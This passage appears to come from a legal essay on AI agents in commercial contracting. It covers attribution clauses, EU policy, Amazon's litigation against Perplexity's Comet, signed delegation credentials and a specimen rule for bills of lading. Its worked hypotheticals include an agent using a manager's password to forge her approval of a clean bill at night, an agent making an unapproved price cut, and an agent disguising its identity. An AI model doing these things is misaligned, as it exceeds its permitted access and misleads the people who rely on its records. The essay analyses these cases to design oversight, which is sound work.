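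Now suppose the exporter switches to an AI agent that lacks this hold, and the agent cuts the price of 100 bags from $400 to $360. That costs the exporter $4,000. The draft offers the parties a choice of consequences for using an ineligible system:

| Term in the contract | Result |
|---|---|
| The contract's terms do not cover the act | The general law decides, and probably binds the exporter |
| The exporter is in breach of contract | The buyer has a claim but no loss, since it pays less |
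| The exporter is bound, must indemnify the buyer for any loss and, if the parties so choose, cannot plead that the outcome was unexpected | The exporter sells at $360 |

Whichever term they choose, the exporter probably sells at $360. That is reasonable, because the exporter chose the system. But companies that want an unapproved price cut to have no effect need a different clause, such as "a change of price takes effect only when the managers named in the annex have confirmed it".

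The parties also need to define "unexpected outcome" carefully. Under article 8 of the Model Law, a private limit of $380 does not release the exporter from a sale at $360. But one of the draft's definitions covers any action that deviates from the parameters the user set in accordance with the contract. If the parties combine that definition with the term that releases the user from unexpected outcomes, a private limit the buyer knew nothing about could undo the sale. A buyer should accept that combination only if it can see the limits.

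Some versions of the attribution term also let the exporter keep or reject an unexpected deal, as long as it gives prompt notice. As with ratification, the exporter could wait to see how coffee prices moved before deciding, so the parties would benefit from defining "prompt" in hours.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner point out that an agreement on attribution affects only the parties. A bank that later takes the bill of lading is not bound by the agreement and normally cannot enforce it.

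### The European Commission's plans

The European Commission also seems to prefer contract terms to legislation. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had considered integrating the UN's Model Law or using recommendations and voluntary contract terms in a discussion paper. Commissioner Michael McGrath later welcomed the support for the voluntary approach, according to Agence Europe's *High Level Forum on Justice for Growth*. MLex's *EU interested in automated contracting but new regulation unlikely, report shows* attributes the reluctance to legislate to "regulatory fatigue" among member states.

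Model terms for AI contracting could require human approval, but a company that dislikes the requirement can leave it out. According to the European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, an expert group began meeting in July 2026 to help develop model terms and guidance on choosing a system. The Commission has scheduled a public webinar on each for 9 and 10 December. It also lists four studies on the subject, the latest dated 1 June 2026.

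Consumer law may produce binding rules sooner. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, from a Brussels think tank, urges the EU to use its planned Digital Fairness Act to clarify whether contracts made through AI agents are valid. It also calls for clearer rules on who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong product. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act* predicts targeted additions to consumer law rather than a separate statute on automated contracting. Such consumer rules would do little for a coffee exporter selling to another company.

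### What a platform can refuse

A platform can also ban AI agents altogether. This goes further than reserving an act, because customers' agents are then not allowed even to browse. The main legal test so far is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that shops for users.

In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in its store. It accused Perplexity of disguising its assistant, Comet, as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon then sued under federal and Californian anti-hacking statutes. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction that barred Comet from Amazon's store, even when customers had let it use their accounts.

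The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated that injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. The court therefore held that the customer had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, and that Perplexity probably had not.

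The court did not decide whether the result would be the same for a more autonomous agent, or for one that contacts a website directly from its maker's servers. Nor did it decide whether Amazon could sue for breach of its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). In the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the contract claim.

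On the evening of 20 September, Amazon also took the more direct step of blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and began telling customers in a popup that an "unauthorized AI agent" violates the conditions they agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon's interests are partly commercial, since it also objects that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages.

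If a platform blocks an agent's purchase, nobody has to decide whether the purchase is void, but the platform has to recognise the agent first. A platform for electronic bills of lading has some advantages over a shop, because it has a contract with every user and could refuse to issue a bill until a named person confirms it. However, it still cannot easily tell that person from software that has their password.

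### How to prove that a person decided

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that people sign a digital credential for each AI agent they use. If a carrier adopted the idea for its bills of lading, it could work as follows:

1. A manager signs a delegation with a cryptographic key linked to her identity. It identifies her, the AI agent and the agent's relevant properties.
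2. The delegation states what the agent may do. Here it may issue bills for bagged coffee on one route, worth up to $200,000 each and $2 million a day, until the end of the year.
3. The agent sends the delegation to the platform along with its instruction to issue a bill.
4. The platform checks that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for this manager, and that her permission covers this bill. Otherwise it refuses.
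5. The platform keeps the delegation, the instruction and the result, so that an auditor can check them later.

The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, established login protocols used, for example, to give an app access to someone's calendar. South and colleagues also outline a way to turn permissions written in ordinary language into precise rules a computer can apply.

The main advantage is that the other side can see the agent's limits. A carrier can instruct its agent not to issue bills above $200,000, but the agent may not follow the instruction, and the platform is not told about it. South and colleagues give a medical example in which a doctor's AI agent that cannot process video logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent ignores a specialist's video assessment it receives from the portal, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that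 it did not use all the information. If the portal had been told about the limitation, it could have requested that a human review the video. Similarly, a bill of lading platform could request a separate examination report if it were told that the carrier's agent could not inspect cargo.

A delegation is evidence only that the agent has a standing mandate. The manager would have to sign again to show that she approved the bill for the 400 bags, and her signature should cover a digital fingerprint of both the finished bill and the loading record she saw. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. If the agent later removed the words "12 bags wet" from the bill, the code would no longer match the one she signed.

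South and colleagues offer a design with example uses. They do not list a trial among their contributions, although the login protocols they build on are widely used. Other arrangements could also supply evidence of a person's approval. Evrotrust already sells automated signing, sproof has proposed wallet confirmation, and the American Arbitration Association is still promoting its Legal Context Protocol. No court appears to have had to decide from any such evidence whether a person really approved an AI agent's act.

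Even a perfect signature record shows only that somebody used the manager's key. The Bank of America employees who signed affidavits without reading them could have left a complete record of genuine signatures. An inspector should therefore also check whether the approver opened the loading record and how long they spent on it. The inspector could also plant false drafts among the real ones, much as Anthropic's experiment substituted dangerous commands, and count how many the approvers stop. The platform would have to ensure that no planted bill took effect.

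The carrier and the platform have these records, but a later holder of the bill does not, so it makes sense to require the carrier to prove that it complied. The platform's copy is more reliable because the carrier cannot rewrite it after a dispute begins.

### A specimen rule for bills of lading

The following rule combines these choices with the three requirements that the earlier tests support for bills of lading:

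1. An identified person or a tested instrument must examine the cargo, and the carrier must keep the result as a loading record.
2. A carrier may let an AI agent issue bills of lading only under a mandate that a named employee has signed. The mandate must limit the value of each bill and the total value per day.
3. If the loading record contains an adverse or unclear remark, a named person must compare it with the finished bill and approve the bill before it is issued. The carrier must give that person enough time and the power to refuse.
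4. A breach does not affect the rights of anyone who takes the bill in good faith. If the carrier discovers a breach while the exporter still holds the bill, it must offer a corrected one.
5. The carrier must prove that it complied. If it cannot, it pays a penalty and may not rely on any clause, such as "quantity unknown", that weakens what the bill states about the goods.
6. Anyone who knowingly creates a false record of approval commits an offence.

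The fifth paragraph concerns clauses that carriers add to their bills of lading. A country bound by the Hague-Visby Rules may not be free to remove the defences that the convention itself gives carriers.

In each case below, the port clerk has recorded that 12 of the 400 bags are wet, and the exporter has sent a draft describing all 400 as in apparent good order.

### A person approved the bill

The carrier's AI agent prepares a clean bill of lading but cannot issue it alone because the loading record contains a remark. The manager sees the two documents side by side and adds "12 bags wet" to the bill. The exporter replaces the wet bags before the ship leaves in order to get a clean bill.

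Suppose instead that the manager assumes the bags have dried and approves the clean bill. If they were still visibly wet at loading, the buyer can recover $4,800 from the carrier, because the rule does not make approval a defence against a holder. The carrier pays no penalty, because the manager compared the documents but reached the wrong conclusion. If approval were a complete defence, the carrier could shift the cost of its mistakes to the buyer by having an employee approve the bill.

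### Nobody approved it, and a good-faith buyer holds it

This time the agent misreads the loading record and issues the clean bill without asking anyone. The bill is valid, so the buyer recovers $4,800 from the carrier for the mouldy bags, as it would under existing law. The carrier also pays a penalty.

If another ten bags are missing and the bill contains the words "quantity unknown", the buyer is better off than under existing law, where that clause might defeat its claim for those bags. Because the carrier broke the rule, it cannot rely on the clause and owes another $4,000.

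The bill could carry a mark showing whether someone approved it, but this would give the bank only limited help. Most bills would properly have no mark because their loading records contain no remarks, and the bank cannot see those records, so it could not tell whether a mark was missing improperly. If a missing mark counted as a warning, banks would have to investigate ordinary bills or risk losing their protection. A holder should lose that protection only if they actually knew that the bill needed approval and did not have it.

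### The record of approval is false

The AI agent used the manager's password to approve the clean bill at 2.14 in the morning, while she was asleep. The carrier's records list the approval as hers. According to the platform's log, the approval arrived less than a second after the draft, and nobody opened the loading record.

The buyer still recovers its $4,800, as it would if there were no record of approval. The carrier pays the penalty because it cannot prove that it complied. Whether anyone has committed an offence depends on how the agent came to use the password. An employee who set up the agent to approve bills in the manager's name probably has. If the agent found the password in a file and used it to finish its task, without anyone intending this, there may be nobody to prosecute. The carrier's penalty should therefore not depend on anyone's knowledge.

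The case is harder if the manager did click, but released 300 such bills in ten minutes. She had two seconds for each, so she cannot have compared it with its loading record, and the carrier has broken the rule. She also created a false record if the button she clicked was labelled "I have compared this bill with the loading record", but not if it was labelled "Release". The carrier designs the screen and would probably choose "Release", so the regulator should prescribe the wording.
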